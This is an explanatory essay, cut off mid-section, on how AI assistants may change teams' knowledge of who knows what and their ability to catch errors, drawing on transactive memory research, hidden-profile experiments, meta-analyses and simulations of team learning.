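# How AI assistants change what teams know and how well they catch errors

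## Who knows what in a team, and where an AI assistant enters

A transactive memory system consists of the knowledge divided among a group's members, their shared awareness of who knows what, and their habits of drawing on one another. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1985 to explain how couples remember things between them. Researchers have since applied it to many kinds of work groups, including software developers, anesthesia teams and air traffic controllers (Lewis and Herndon, 2011, *Transactive Memory Systems*). Teams like these rely partly on their divided knowledge for error catching, which means noticing and correcting a mistake by a person or a machine before it does harm. People now ask AI assistants many of the questions they once asked a colleague, and some teams have given a machine a role of its own. Either change could make a team better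 or worse at catching errors.

### A question about refunds

Suppose five people maintain the payment system of a company that sells concert tickets. When a customer of one particular bank, Northbank, returns a ticket on the day of purchase, the system delays the refund until the next morning. Only Ruth, one of the five, knows why. Four years ago, before the others joined, Northbank's software treated a same-day refund as both a cancellation and a refund, and paid the customer twice. Ruth added a rule to delay these refunds but never wrote down the reason. Her colleagues have all seen the rule, and most of them assume it is a fraud check.

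Dov has received many complaints about slow refunds. He wants to drop the delay for tickets under 20 euros because he thinks hardly anyone commits fraud for so little, and he asks Ruth which file holds the setting. Ruth could answer in one line, but she asks why he needs the file. When he explains his plan, she tells him about the double payments, which corrects his mistake. Dov, who looks after the contracts with the banks, then remembers that a second bank, Southbank, moved to Northbank's software in March. Ruth did not know this. The rule does not cover Southbank, so the company has probably been refunding some of Southbank's customers twice since the spring.

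Nobody had scheduled a review. Ruth knew the reason for the rule, Dov knew about Southbank's move, and neither fact was alarming by itself. Researchers who study group decisions call a task like this a hidden profile, meaning that the group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

If Dov asks an AI assistant that can read the company's code, it finds the file in seconds. The result then depends on how he words his request, what people wrote down, and how good the assistant is. If he just asks for the change, he may get it with every test passing, because nobody wrote a test for a reason that only Ruth knew. Northbank's customers then start receiving double refunds on cheap tickets. A more careful assistant might warn Dov that the rule has no stated reason and suggest that he find whoever added it. He then asks Ruth, and the team loses nothing.

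The outcome is better if Ruth did file a report four years ago and the assistant can search it. Dov gets the true reason at once, and Ruth is not interrupted. But Southbank stays hidden unless the assistant can also read the bank contracts and connects them to the report. A correct answer to Dov's question would fix his mistake but not Ruth's. Ruth also would not learn that her colleagues misread the rule, and Dov would not learn that she is the person to ask.

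### Wegner's theory

Psychologists divide one person's memory into encoding (taking information in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back). Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel argued in their 1985 chapter that people in close contact divide these processes among themselves, and *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) developed the argument into an analysis of the "group mind". In the ticket company, the team encodes news from a bank by passing it to Dov, because everyone treats bank contracts as Dov's responsibility. Dov stores the details, and the others remember only that Dov has them. To retrieve a detail, they work out whom to ask and then ask.

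The directory is the part of a team's memory that records who knows what, and it exists only in members' heads. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare it to computers with separate memories, which can share what they hold if each keeps a short, current record of what the others contain. Strangers base their first entries on stereotypes about age or sex. Better entries come later through contact, when people agree on duties, hear about each other's past and interests, or notice who got a piece of news first and who spent longest on it. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* describes an entry as linking a task, an expertise and a person, and distinguishes how accurate these beliefs are from how widely members share them. For example, four colleagues could agree that Dov is the expert on refund rules and all be wrong.

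Wegner and colleagues also tested what happens when someone imposes a new division of memory work on people who already have one. They recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and paired others with strangers. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences with key words from seven fields, such as food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs which partner was the expert on each field, and gave the rest no instructions on dividing the work. Without instructions, the couples recalled more items between them than the strangers did, 31.4 against 27.6. With assigned experts, the couples recalled fewer, 23.8 against 30.1.

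The couples' advantage in the free condition was barely statistically significant, while the evidence for the reversal was much stronger. Students memorizing trivia for a few minutes are also very different from a payments team. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect that a new place to ask questions could disrupt a team with a good directory of who knows what, even where it helps a team of strangers.

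The theory is usually summarized as "knowing who knows what," but Lewis and Herndon object that this leaves out most of it. Members must also know different things, and they must deal with one another, because each exchange corrects the directory, which then guides the next exchange. These exchanges produce what Wegner called integrations, pieces of knowledge that no member had before, such as the discovery about Southbank.

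Researchers can seldom observe such exchanges directly, so they mostly infer a transactive memory system from three signs: members know different things (specialization), trust one another's knowledge (credibility), and combine it smoothly (coordination). Kyle Lewis's 2003 scale has 15 items in three parts, one for each sign, according to the UCSD Department of Psychiatry's summary, *Transactive Memory System (TMS)*. Lewis and Herndon insist that the signs are indicators of such a system, not components of it, and that none of them means much alone. For example, a team with a strict hierarchy or a good schedule can score high on coordination without any transactive memory. An AI assistant might likewise make work run smoothly among people who have stopped learning about each other.

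Transactive memory is part of team cognition, the broader term for how a team holds and processes knowledge, including its shared understanding of the task and situation. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pools studies and finds that team cognition is linked to better performance. It contrasts transactive memory with shared mental models, which consist of knowledge that members hold in common. All five maintainers can trace a payment from card to bank, and Dov understood Ruth's explanation in a minute because he shared that knowledge, although Ruth was the only one who could give the explanation.

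### Three roles for an AI

As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can easily find Dov's file. Many of the experiments on people and AI used far weaker systems, so results that depend on how often the AI makes mistakes may soon be out of date, though results about who talks to whom should last longer.

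An AI can serve as a private assistant to one team member, an adviser to the whole group, or a member with its own role. One product can serve in all three ways, but each affects the directory differently.

With a private assistant, nobody else sees the question or the answer. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) groups studies by how their teams worked. In the largest cluster, 18 studies or 34 percent, a single AI helps a single person, who makes the final decision. These studies include no colleagues, so they cannot show what happens to a team's directory of who knows what. The 14 knowledge workers whom Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* often asked the AI before asking their colleagues. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) raises the concern, so far only a hypothesis, that opinionated models can shift their users' views, so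 members who each work in a private session may drift apart without noticing.

People were remembering where to find information instead of the information itself before chatbots existed. Wegner observed this with online search. "We're just remembering a different range of things," he says in Bloom's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. But when Dov relies on a machine, his directory lists the assistant where it might have listed Ruth.

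When an assistant advises the whole group, everyone can see its answers. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compares two designs for pairs of programmers. In one, a shared AI addresses both people and joins their conversation. In the other, each person has a separate AI that talks only to that person. If Dov had asked his question to an assistant in the team's chat channel, Ruth could have read the answer and objected.

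A group becomes a human-autonomy team when a machine fills its own role and must coordinate with the people. For example, an AI agent that compares the company's books with the banks' records every night might have the first evidence of double refunds at Southbank. The team would need the agent to push that information, which means offering it before anyone asks. People cannot pull information, or ask for it, if they don't know there is anything to ask about. The workers Meske and colleagues interviewed described assistants that reacted to requests but did not push information, lacked information about their users' expertise, and retained nothing about them between chats. Lasting memory would fix the last problem, but would not by itself make an assistant offer information unprompted.

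*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) reviews a framework in which people add an intelligent agent to their transactive memory, their directory of who knows what, once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially a complex one.

### What a team might lose, and what it might gain

A team's directory of who knows what may go stale. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) explains how this could happen in software teams. Developers keep the directory current by consulting each other, so it may decay if AI becomes an alternative source of expertise and they consult each other less. A stale directory is dangerous because people keep acting on it. Lewis and Herndon recount a 2007 experiment in which groups doing an assembly task had one member replaced, kept to their old division of knowledge, and performed worse as a result. When coaches had such groups stop and reflect on what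 they knew, the groups did better than those whose membership never changed.

Members' knowledge may also become more alike. If all five maintainers learn how refunds work from one model, they will tend to know the same things and share the model's mistakes. Checkers who tend to fail on the same cases have correlated errors, so adding more of them helps less. The team may also lose unique human knowledge, meaning what a person gets right and the AI gets wrong. Meske and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and others in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced this unique knowledge.

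*Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, from Texas McCombs, the business school of the University of Texas at Austin, contains what looks like the opposite prediction, that AI helps individuals specialize so fast that they can no longer follow each other's work or even tell who knows what. Both could happen in one team, with members' beliefs becoming more alike as their work becomes more specialized. A study that measured only one of these changes would miss the other.

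Team members may also check less. Teams use redundancy, having more than one person or machine check the same thing, as when a colleague reviews Dov's code before it goes live. But people often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing, so a second reviewer does not double the protection. Machines can also lead to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, and so miss or repeat its errors. Dov may take the assistant's passing tests as proof that the code works, and the reviewer may assume that Dov and the assistant have both checked it. However, in interviews by Meske and colleagues, participants said they verified what the AI told them, and some said they took a colleague's or supervisor's word without checking. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they are a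 reason not to assume that people check human advice more closely than an AI's.

The rival view is that an assistant adds a capable checker and frees experts for harder questions. The refund case supports this view more than it may seem to. Ruth and Dov caught the Southbank error by luck, because she happened to ask why and he remembered March. On a busier day, she would have just sent him the file name. An assistant with access to the contracts and the code might have caught the error the week Southbank switched. And if most of the questions Ruth gets need only a file name, an assistant could answer them, and she could use the time saved to write the missing test.

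Some recent work tries to build the directory automatically, or to capture the knowledge it points to. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes AI memory that records decisions, their context and the lessons of past failures while people work, without anyone having to curate it. If Ruth had worked with such a system four years ago, it would have recorded her reason. *Hivemind* also acknowledges that the memory can capture traces of what people know from context and exchange, but not bodily skill or knowledge that an organization holds collectively. A study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025) tried using automatically generated questions and reports to build awareness of who knows what, though with only seven members of one venture firm and for about three weeks. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment, examines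 more broadly whether AI can itself provide some of what human teammates provide, including expertise sharing.

If an AI assistant can substitute for a team's knowledge of who knows what, letting that knowledge decay may do little harm. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a meta-analysis, finds that team cognition matters most for performance when a team has few substitutes for it, and technology is one of the possible substitutes. In 2011, Lewis and Herndon were skeptical of the substitutes then available. They noted that document repositories and expert-finding tools improved people's knowledge of who knows what but did not explain how well teams performed. Their explanation was that the tools lacked the real exchange that would refine this knowledge and produce new knowledge. A modern assistant comes closer to meeting their requirements than a search page did because it can hold a conversation,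 but colleagues may still not learn anything about each other through it.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Transactive memory development in the emerging digital environment*, expect both opportunities and challenges, which could come at different times. In simulations by Anderson, Figge and Lewis, reported in Texas McCombs' *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, teams gain from AI early and then lose much of the gain. Timing matters most when the assistant itself makes the mistake. Catching it takes oversight capacity, the ability of a group of people to notice, understand and correct an AI system's errors, now and in later years. Even after Ruth has left the ticket company, and after several years in which nobody needed to ask her, somebody there still has to know why the refunds wait.

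## Does knowing who knows what help human teams?

If a team gains little from knowing who knows what, an AI assistant does little harm by weakening that knowledge. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether this knowledge helps human teams, first with students who built radios and later with surveys of working teams.

### The radio experiments

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught students to assemble transistor radios. Some trained in groups of three and others alone. A week later, the students who had trained together stayed in their groups, and those who had trained alone joined new groups of three. Each group recalled the procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer assembly errors.

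To find out why, the researchers filmed the groups and rated the tapes on whether members remembered different parts of the assembly, how smoothly they worked together, and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of radios. The three signs, specialization, coordination and credibility, come from these ratings. Liang and colleagues concluded that training together helped mainly by producing a transactive memory system, though they inferred it from the tapes and never measured it directly.

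The design left other explanations open. People who have spent an hour together may be more at ease with each other, or they may have learned more about radios by watching two other beginners. In 1996 Moreland, Argote and Krishnan added two kinds of group to test these possibilities. In one, members trained alone but did a team-building exercise together before the test. In the other, members trained in one group and took the test in another. Both kinds did worse than groups whose members trained and took the test together. The first result counts against familiarity alone as the explanation, and the second counts against the idea that group training just teaches people more about radios or about working in groups.

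In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky trained students individually, then told each group how skilled each member was at the various parts of the job. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, although their members had not talked beforehand. So knowing who is good at what seems to help by itself, and an outsider can provide that information.

This is the best causal evidence in the field, because the researchers decided which groups got a directory. But the groups were trios of students who had not worked together before, and they did one small task with a known right answer. The researchers also counted only the errors left in the finished radio, so the results don't show whether a group avoided a mistake or a partner noticed and fixed it.

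### Lewis's questionnaire

Few companies would let psychologists film their staff and rate the tapes. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, offered a cheaper method, the 15-item questionnaire that most later studies of working teams rely on. She tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of MBA students doing consulting projects and 27 teams from technology companies. Members rate how far they agree with statements about their team. *Perceived Subgroups, TMS, and Team Performance* gives one sample for each sign. In substance, members are asked whether they agree that:

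- everyone on the team is an expert in some part of the job (specialization)
- they could rely on what their colleagues knew (credibility)
- the team coordinated its work well (coordination)

These statements don't measure whether members are right about who knows what. All five people in the ticket company could strongly agree with every statement even if most of them mistook Ruth's refund rule for a fraud check.

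Agreeing with any of four items in Lewis's questionnaire lowers the score, and one of those items is about checking. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015), which adapts the questionnaire for romantic partners, words it as "When my partner provides information, I want to double-check it for myself." People who want to check therefore get a lower credibility score. That makes sense for measuring whether members rely on each other, since they can't divide up memory work while redoing everyone else's share. But a payments team whose members habitually verify each other's claims could score below a team whose members take everything on trust, and the second team might let more mistakes through. One item in 15 can't change a score much, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of good checking.

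The three signs mean little separately, so Lewis and Herndon warn researchers against using the coordination score to measure how efficiently members retrieve knowledge from each other, or the specialization score alone to track the system's growth. Some researchers also change the questionnaire. *Perceived Subgroups, TMS, and Team Performance* dropped five of the 15 items because they fitted its data poorly, which makes its scores harder to compare with those of other studies.

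### What the pooled studies find

Two meta-analyses combined the results of many studies to estimate the correlation between a team's transactive memory and its performance, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus analyzed 65 studies covering 3,738 groups. In 2017, they and three colleagues repeated the analysis with 128 studies. Both meta-analyses also looked at teamwork behavior, such as planning and coordinating, and at shared mental models, the knowledge that members hold in common.

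| Correlation | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactive memory and team performance | .44 | .29 |
| Transactive memory and teamwork behavior | .62 | .44 |
| Shared mental models and team performance | .32 | .39 |
| Shared mental models and teamwork behavior | .29 | .32 |

The figures include a correction for unreliable measurement, which raises them somewhat. Without the correction, the link between transactive memory and performance was .37 in 2010 and .25 in 2017.

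Transactive memory accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in performance between teams in the original analysis but only about 8 percent in the update, based on squaring the correlations. The added studies must have found much weaker links than the older ones. If the older studies kept their results and weight in the update, the average correlation in the added studies is only about .19.

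DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that teams have become more specialized and scattered, so a common understanding of the task may matter more for success, while knowing whom to ask still makes the work run smoothly. Another possible explanation is that early studies of a new idea often report large effects because weak results are harder to publish, and the estimate then shrinks as evidence accumulates. The link is unlikely to vanish altogether. In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take about 200 unpublished studies with null results to reduce it to .05.

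The true correlation also varies widely, from .07 to .51 in most settings according to the 2017 update, so some teams benefit a lot from transactive memory and others hardly at all. *Conditioning team cognition* reports an average of .35 for team cognition as a whole, which varies between .22 and .42 with the make-up of the team and the nature of its boundaries. These results do not independently confirm the 2017 figures. The two analyses cover almost the same number of teams, 7,778 and 7,775, so they probably use largely the same studies.

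Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Transactive memory systems in context*, pooled 76 studies of transactive memory alone. They found that its link with performance was stronger in countries where people accept large differences in power and feel strong loyalty to their own group. Teams with good leaders and capable members tend to have more developed systems, and teams with more varied information tend to have less developed ones. The last result fits the theory poorly, because teams whose members know very different things have the most to gain from a directory of who knows what but seem to have the most trouble building one.

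These findings depend on researchers measuring performance well. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation between transactive memory and performance was .42 when studies used objective measures, such as a score in a simulation, and .50 when they used someone's judgment. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected such a gap for team cognition, partly because a rater who sees a team getting along well may rate its results more highly. The correlation with teamwork behavior differed more by study design, at .49 in experiments and .78 in other designs. In many surveys, the same people describe both the team's knowledge and its teamwork, and a member who likes the team will tend to praise both. Success may also come first, since a team that has just won a contract has good reason to trust its members' expertise.

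*Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* (Zhou and Pazos, 2020) found that transactive memory is linked more strongly to how members feel about their team than to how the team behaves or performs. The way a study measured transactive memory made no difference, which gives some support to Lewis's questionnaire. But because these measures predict members' feelings better than the team's results, they are a poor guide to whether a team notices its mistakes.

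Few of the pooled results measure error catching directly. The outcomes include the number of targets destroyed in a simulated battle, the population left at the end of a simulated disaster, and clients' ratings of a team's work. A team can do well on any of these by working fast or planning well. A rare, expensive mistake like a double refund may also not show up for years. The meta-analyses make it plausible that knowing who knows what helps teams catch errors, but they don't measure how much it helps.

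### When a member leaves or the directory is wrong

The groups in the 2007 assembly experiment that replaced one member but kept their old division of knowledge show how a good directory can become a liability. Lewis and Herndon report that these groups did badly because members made errors in assigning and retrieving knowledge, not because of gaps in what the group knew. In the ticket company, this would be like Dov's colleagues still forwarding every bank notice to him after he had moved to another department. Dov would have the notices, but nobody who could act on them would read them.

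A directory can also be wrong from the start. In an experiment by Hollingshead and Fraidin (2003), people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partner knew, and the guesses shaped who took responsibility for which topics. Acting on a wrong guess can make it true. If everyone assumes that the youngest maintainer is the expert on the new payment app, she gets all the questions about it and eventually becomes the expert, while what she knew best goes unused.

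Lewis's questionnaire would miss such errors, but some researchers have measured accuracy directly. Austin (2003) studied established groups at a large apparel and sporting goods company. His measure combined how much members knew, how specialized they were, how far they agreed about who was expert in what, and whether those beliefs were correct. Groups with higher scores met more of their goals and got better evaluations from both outsiders and their own members. The outside evaluations make this stronger evidence than most surveys, though a study of one company cannot rule out that members of good groups learn more about each other.

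It also matters whether one person or the whole team knows who knows what. *The Catalyst Effect* compares teams in which one central member has this knowledge with teams in which each member has part of it. In its experiment, the teams with a central member made better decisions because that person drew out the others' facts and connected them. But if the central member leaves, the team loses all of this knowledge, a weakness that a short experiment cannot reveal.

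Familiarity can also hurt a team, even when nobody leaves. Lewis and Herndon cite an argument by Skilton and Dooley (2010) that people who work together repeatedly on creative tasks exchange less information and settle too quickly on a poor solution. And some groups manage without a developed transactive memory system. Volunteers and officials often coordinate well after a disaster, although their membership and goals keep changing. Yoon and Kim argue that changing membership and AI teammates both call for rethinking how transactive memory forms. The classic theory assumed that people stay together long enough to learn about each other.

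### Facts that never come up

In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that transactive memory correlated less strongly with performance in decision-making teams (.30) than in teams that carry out physical tasks together (.47) or project teams (.54). They had expected it to matter most in decision-making teams. One possible reason for the weaker correlation is that groups in discussion often fail to bring up what their members know.

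Stasser and Titus demonstrated this failure in 1985 with the first hidden-profile experiment. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83 percent of the groups picked the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers gave each member only some of the facts in that candidate's favor. Together, the members still had all the facts they needed, but at most about a quarter of these groups picked the best candidate.

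Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only Ruth knows then has a 30 percent chance of coming up in a meeting of the five maintainers. A fact that all five know comes up unless none of them mentions it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Discussion therefore favors what everybody already knows, even if nobody is hiding anything.

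People also form a preference before the discussion starts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) showed people all the facts after they had formed an opinion from only some of them. Many still failed to see the best answer because they gave more weight to facts that supported their first choice. Groups therefore need to pool their facts, but pooling doesn't guarantee that they find the best answer. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information.

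Knowing who knows what can help a team, provided that the whole team knows it. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) had groups of three solve a murder mystery in which each member held extra clues about one suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who knew most about which suspect, members discussed more of their unique clues and named the culprit more often. Telling each member privately about their own expertise did little good. The announcement gave the others a reason to question the experts and to listen when one mentioned something nobody else had heard of.

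This result connects the directory to error catching more closely than any of the correlations do, because the clue that clears a suspect corrects a mistake the group is about to make. It also suggests that a private AI assistant, however good its answers, cannot show a team who knows what. If Dov learns something from a chat that only he can see, his colleagues do not find out that he is now the person to ask.

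Similar failures have contributed to collisions at sea. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) describes two cases. In 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal after poor communication between the destroyer's bridge and its combat information center contributed to a failure to give way. In 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad hit a tanker, and Josten thinks the bridge team had probably settled on the same wrong picture of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it. The second case suggests a risk of shared mental models, even though they did well in the 2017 meta-analysis. Team members who understand a situation in the same way can coordinate without talking, but if they are wrong, none of them is likely to notice.

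### Mistakes that nobody mentions

People at work often have reasons to keep quiet, unlike members of a team in a hidden-profile experiment. Lewis and Herndon cite a study of security professionals by Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak (2008), who argue that experts with conflicting goals may not share what they know. Theorists of transactive memory had assumed that they would. Clear rules about who owns information and how it may spread can make such experts more willing to share it.

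Even people with the same goals sometimes stay silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. This can happen even when the team's directory of who knows what is perfect. A junior maintainer might know that the refund rule is wrong but say nothing because they also know that Ruth wrote it.

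Amy Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe when its members believe they can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without being punished or embarrassed. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that members of safer teams did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback. Much of this evidence again comes from members' own questionnaire answers, although Edmondson also used interviews and observers' ratings.

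Her earlier study of hospitals, published in 1996, is more directly about errors. She compared medication errors in eight nursing units and found higher recorded error rates in units with good leadership and good working relationships, the opposite of what she expected. Interviews and observation by a researcher who did not know the error rates suggested that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others kept quiet because they feared the consequences. The better-led units probably reported a larger share of their mistakes, rather than making more.

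The study covered only eight units, too few to show how much of the difference came from reporting. But any workplace that judges its checking by its own records has the same problem. If the ticket company logs fewer errors in the year after it adopts an AI assistant, its staff may be making fewer mistakes, noticing fewer of them, or reporting fewer of those they notice. The company can't tell which without an independent count of the mistakes, which is why experiments on checking usually plant the errors in advance.

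## What formal models and simulations predict

Formal models let researchers study how teams catch errors without relying on a workplace's own records. A modeler makes assumptions about how people check work and learn, then works out the consequences. This can show which assumptions affect the results most, but only observation can establish whether real teams behave that way.

### Two people checking the same thing

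Suppose Dov and a reviewer both check a change to the refund code, and each misses a share p of the errors in it. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss a share p × p. But two people often miss the same error, perhaps because it is subtle or because both trusted the same comment in the code. The correlation r between their misses is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors.

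The formula for correlated errors follows from the definition of correlation. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance between the two checkers is then the share of errors that both miss, minus p². Each checker's variance is p(1 − p), and r is the covariance divided by that variance. Rearranging gives:

share that both miss = p² + r · p(1 − p)

| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
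|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 35% | 0 | 12% |
| 35% | 0.5 | 24% |

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12 percent. They also miss about 12 percent if their misses are unrelated but each person relaxes because someone else is checking, and so misses 35 percent. With both problems at once, the pair misses more than one careful person would alone. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second checker no longer reduces misses once sharing the job raises each person's miss rate from 20 percent to about 31 percent. Experiments have to test whether people relax that much.

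Adding checkers helps little when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each checker has a 20 percent chance of missing any given error. On half of all errors, the checkers either all catch the error or all miss it, and on the other half they act independently, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Two checkers together then miss 12 percent of errors, three miss 10.4 percent, and adding more can never bring the rate below 10 percent. Three fully independent checkers would miss 0.8 percent.

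Edward Anderson of Texas McCombs suggests, according to the school, that teams of five to seven people could shrink to three or four, with each person managing three or four AI agents. Such a team might have 16 agents checking its work, but if they all run on one model, they may add little more protection against errors than a single agent would. The team would also have lost two or three people whose mistakes probably differed from the model's.

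### Whether the right person sees the error

The checking formula assumes that both checkers look at the case. In the refund story, the problem was getting the case to Ruth at all. A second calculation, with invented numbers, adds this step.

Suppose Ruth can spot 80 percent of the errors she sees that involve the quirks of particular banks, but her colleagues bring her only half of these cases. Out of 100 such errors, she sees 50 and catches 40. After the team gets an AI assistant, her colleagues take most of their questions to it. Only a fifth of the cases reach Ruth, so she catches 16.

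But the assistant also catches errors. If it catches 60 of the 100, independently of Ruth, 40 remain. Ruth sees 8 of those and catches about 6, so together they catch about 66. That is well above the 40 the team caught before, even though Ruth now catches far fewer.

With the assistant, the number of errors that reach customers falls from 60 to 34, so the team is safer by that measure. But people now catch only 16 percent of the errors the assistant misses, down from 40 percent. This second measure matters most for errors that the assistant introduces itself and can't recognize. The assistant catches none of those, so the team's catch rate for them falls from 40 percent to 16 percent.

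The overall effect depends on how good the AI is. An assistant that caught fewer than about 29 of the 100 errors would leave the team worse off than having no assistant. One that caught 95 would bring the team's total to about 96, and keeping Ruth fully involved would add only about one more. The case for keeping her involved then depends on how much harm the last few errors do. A double refund on a cheap ticket does little harm, but the same calculation applies to errors that could shut down the payment system.

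The team can catch just as many errors when Ruth sees fewer cases, if the assistant sends her the right ones. Suppose the assistant flags the refund rules it cannot explain, so that the fifth of cases Ruth sees includes half of the errors the assistant misses. She then catches 16 of the remaining 40, and the total rises to 76. The team would reach the same total by adding the assistant and keeping its old habits, but Ruth now spends less than half as much time on cases.

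This calculation holds the routing fixed, but routing changes as people learn whom to ask. *The role of transactive memory in the formation of organizational routines* (Miller, Choi and Pentland, 2014) uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and affect each other. The actors search for someone with the skill a job requires and remember whom they found. Transactive memory forms through these early searches. By this logic, an assistant that makes the search unnecessary also prevents the memory from forming. The share of cases that reach Ruth could therefore keep falling, especially among new colleagues who have never had to look for her.

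### Twelve times as productive, then three

*AI-Human Learning Systems* (Figge, Anderson and Lewis, 2026, in *Strategic Organization*) simulates how such changes play out over five years; the study did not follow real teams using AI for that long. It models three kinds of knowledge that affect one another: individuals' knowledge, the team's collective knowledge, and the AI's knowledge. According to Texas McCombs, the model builds on earlier work with software engineering teams.

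With typical settings, the model predicts that AI speeds up both individual and collective learning at first, and the team's productivity climbs to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity begins to decline after six months, and three years later it is about three times its starting level.

The simulation treats knowledge as a stock, like water in a leaking tub. Learning fills the tub, and forgetting drains it. An example with invented numbers shows why the effects take time. Suppose a team has 100 units of collective knowledge and forgets 2 percent of it each week. It must learn 2 units a week to stay level. If colleagues talk half as much and learn only 1 unit a week, the stock sinks gradually toward 50 and is still at about 75 after 35 weeks. Meanwhile, anything that depends on the stock keeps working fairly well.

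Something similar happens in the simulation. Texas McCombs reports that collective knowledge "dropped below collective forgetting after five weeks," which presumably means that the team began to forget faster than it learned. Productivity kept rising for months afterward, so a manager who judged the assistant by the first quarter's output would consider it a success, even though the team's shared knowledge had been shrinking for most of that quarter. An experiment that lasts a few weeks could not detect the decline either.

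The factor of 12.5 compares the team with its own starting point, and new teams also improve without AI. Texas McCombs reports that the peak is higher than a team could reach without AI but doesn't say how productive a team without AI would be three years later. If that team were twice as productive as at the start, the AI team would still be ahead after its fall, but if it were five times as productive, the AI team would be behind. A boom followed by a bust is therefore compatible with AI being a good investment.

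### What makes productivity fall

In the accounts of the simulation, four assumptions together produce the decline:

- Collective knowledge fades unless people keep renewing it.
- AI speeds up specialization so much that colleagues communicate less.
- AI takes over some of the tasks through which people used to build shared knowledge.
- Individuals learn more slowly when the team's collective knowledge is low.

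The fourth mechanism is a feedback loop between collective and individual learning. When collective knowledge shrinks, individual learning also slows, and both reduce productivity. "Because collective and individual learning are intertwined, each depends on the other," Anderson says in the Texas McCombs article. This link also explains part of the early boom, when both kinds of learning rise together. The accounts describe these mechanisms in words and do not show how much each contributes to the fall.

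The first and fourth assumptions fit Lewis and Herndon's account of human teams, whose members keep their directory accurate by dealing with one another. The second is the easiest to dispute. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code could just as well help Dov understand Ruth's work, and some engineers report that AI has made them less specialized. If their experience is typical, one of the main causes of the simulated decline disappears. The third assumption could still hold, because people who can do each other's jobs with an assistant's help have even less reason to consult each other.

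This line of modeling also included overspecialization long before AI assistants. Anderson and Lewis (2005), in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, simulated groups in which staff turnover erodes group knowledge, knowledge goes out of date and members can specialize too much. They concluded that developing a transactive memory system may cause excessive specialization that lowers later productivity. For example, each time Ruth answers a question about refunds, she learns more about refunds and her colleagues have less reason to learn about them. AI may speed up this problem, which well-organized teams already have. The modelers derived the possibility of a decline from their theory of teams, not from evidence about AI.

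Anderson and Lewis's later paper, *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption*, simulates events such as staff turnover, new technology, reorganizations and natural disasters. In the simulations, disrupting individual learning can benefit an organization in the long run, while disrupting collective learning does harm in both the short and the long run. This suggests that an assistant that disrupts only how one person learns their own job might do no lasting damage, and might even help by breaking old habits. An assistant that replaces conversations between colleagues would be harmful because it disrupts collective learning.

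Both earlier models also led to the conclusion that a single power-law learning curve often describes group learning poorly. On such a curve, a group keeps improving with practice, though more and more slowly, and never declines. A company that forecasts the benefits of AI by extending the first months' gains along this curve therefore assumes that the bust won't happen.

Anderson's suggested remedies follow from the mechanisms. Teams might spend more time in meetings, or periodically rotate duties so that people work outside their specialties. For example, the ticket company could have Dov look after the refund rules for a month while Ruth reads the bank contracts. Either remedy would take up some of the time the assistant saves, so the early boom would probably be smaller.

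### How skilled the checkers remain

The simulation measures productivity, which reflects errors only indirectly. Catching an error also depends on how good each checker is, the p in the checking formula. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models how AI use changes one worker's skill over time. The model includes no colleagues, but such changes in skill would also affect how well a team checks its work.

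The worker uses AI with an intensity u between 0 (never) and 1 (for everything). Skill S grows with practice toward a personal maximum M and fades when AI does the work:

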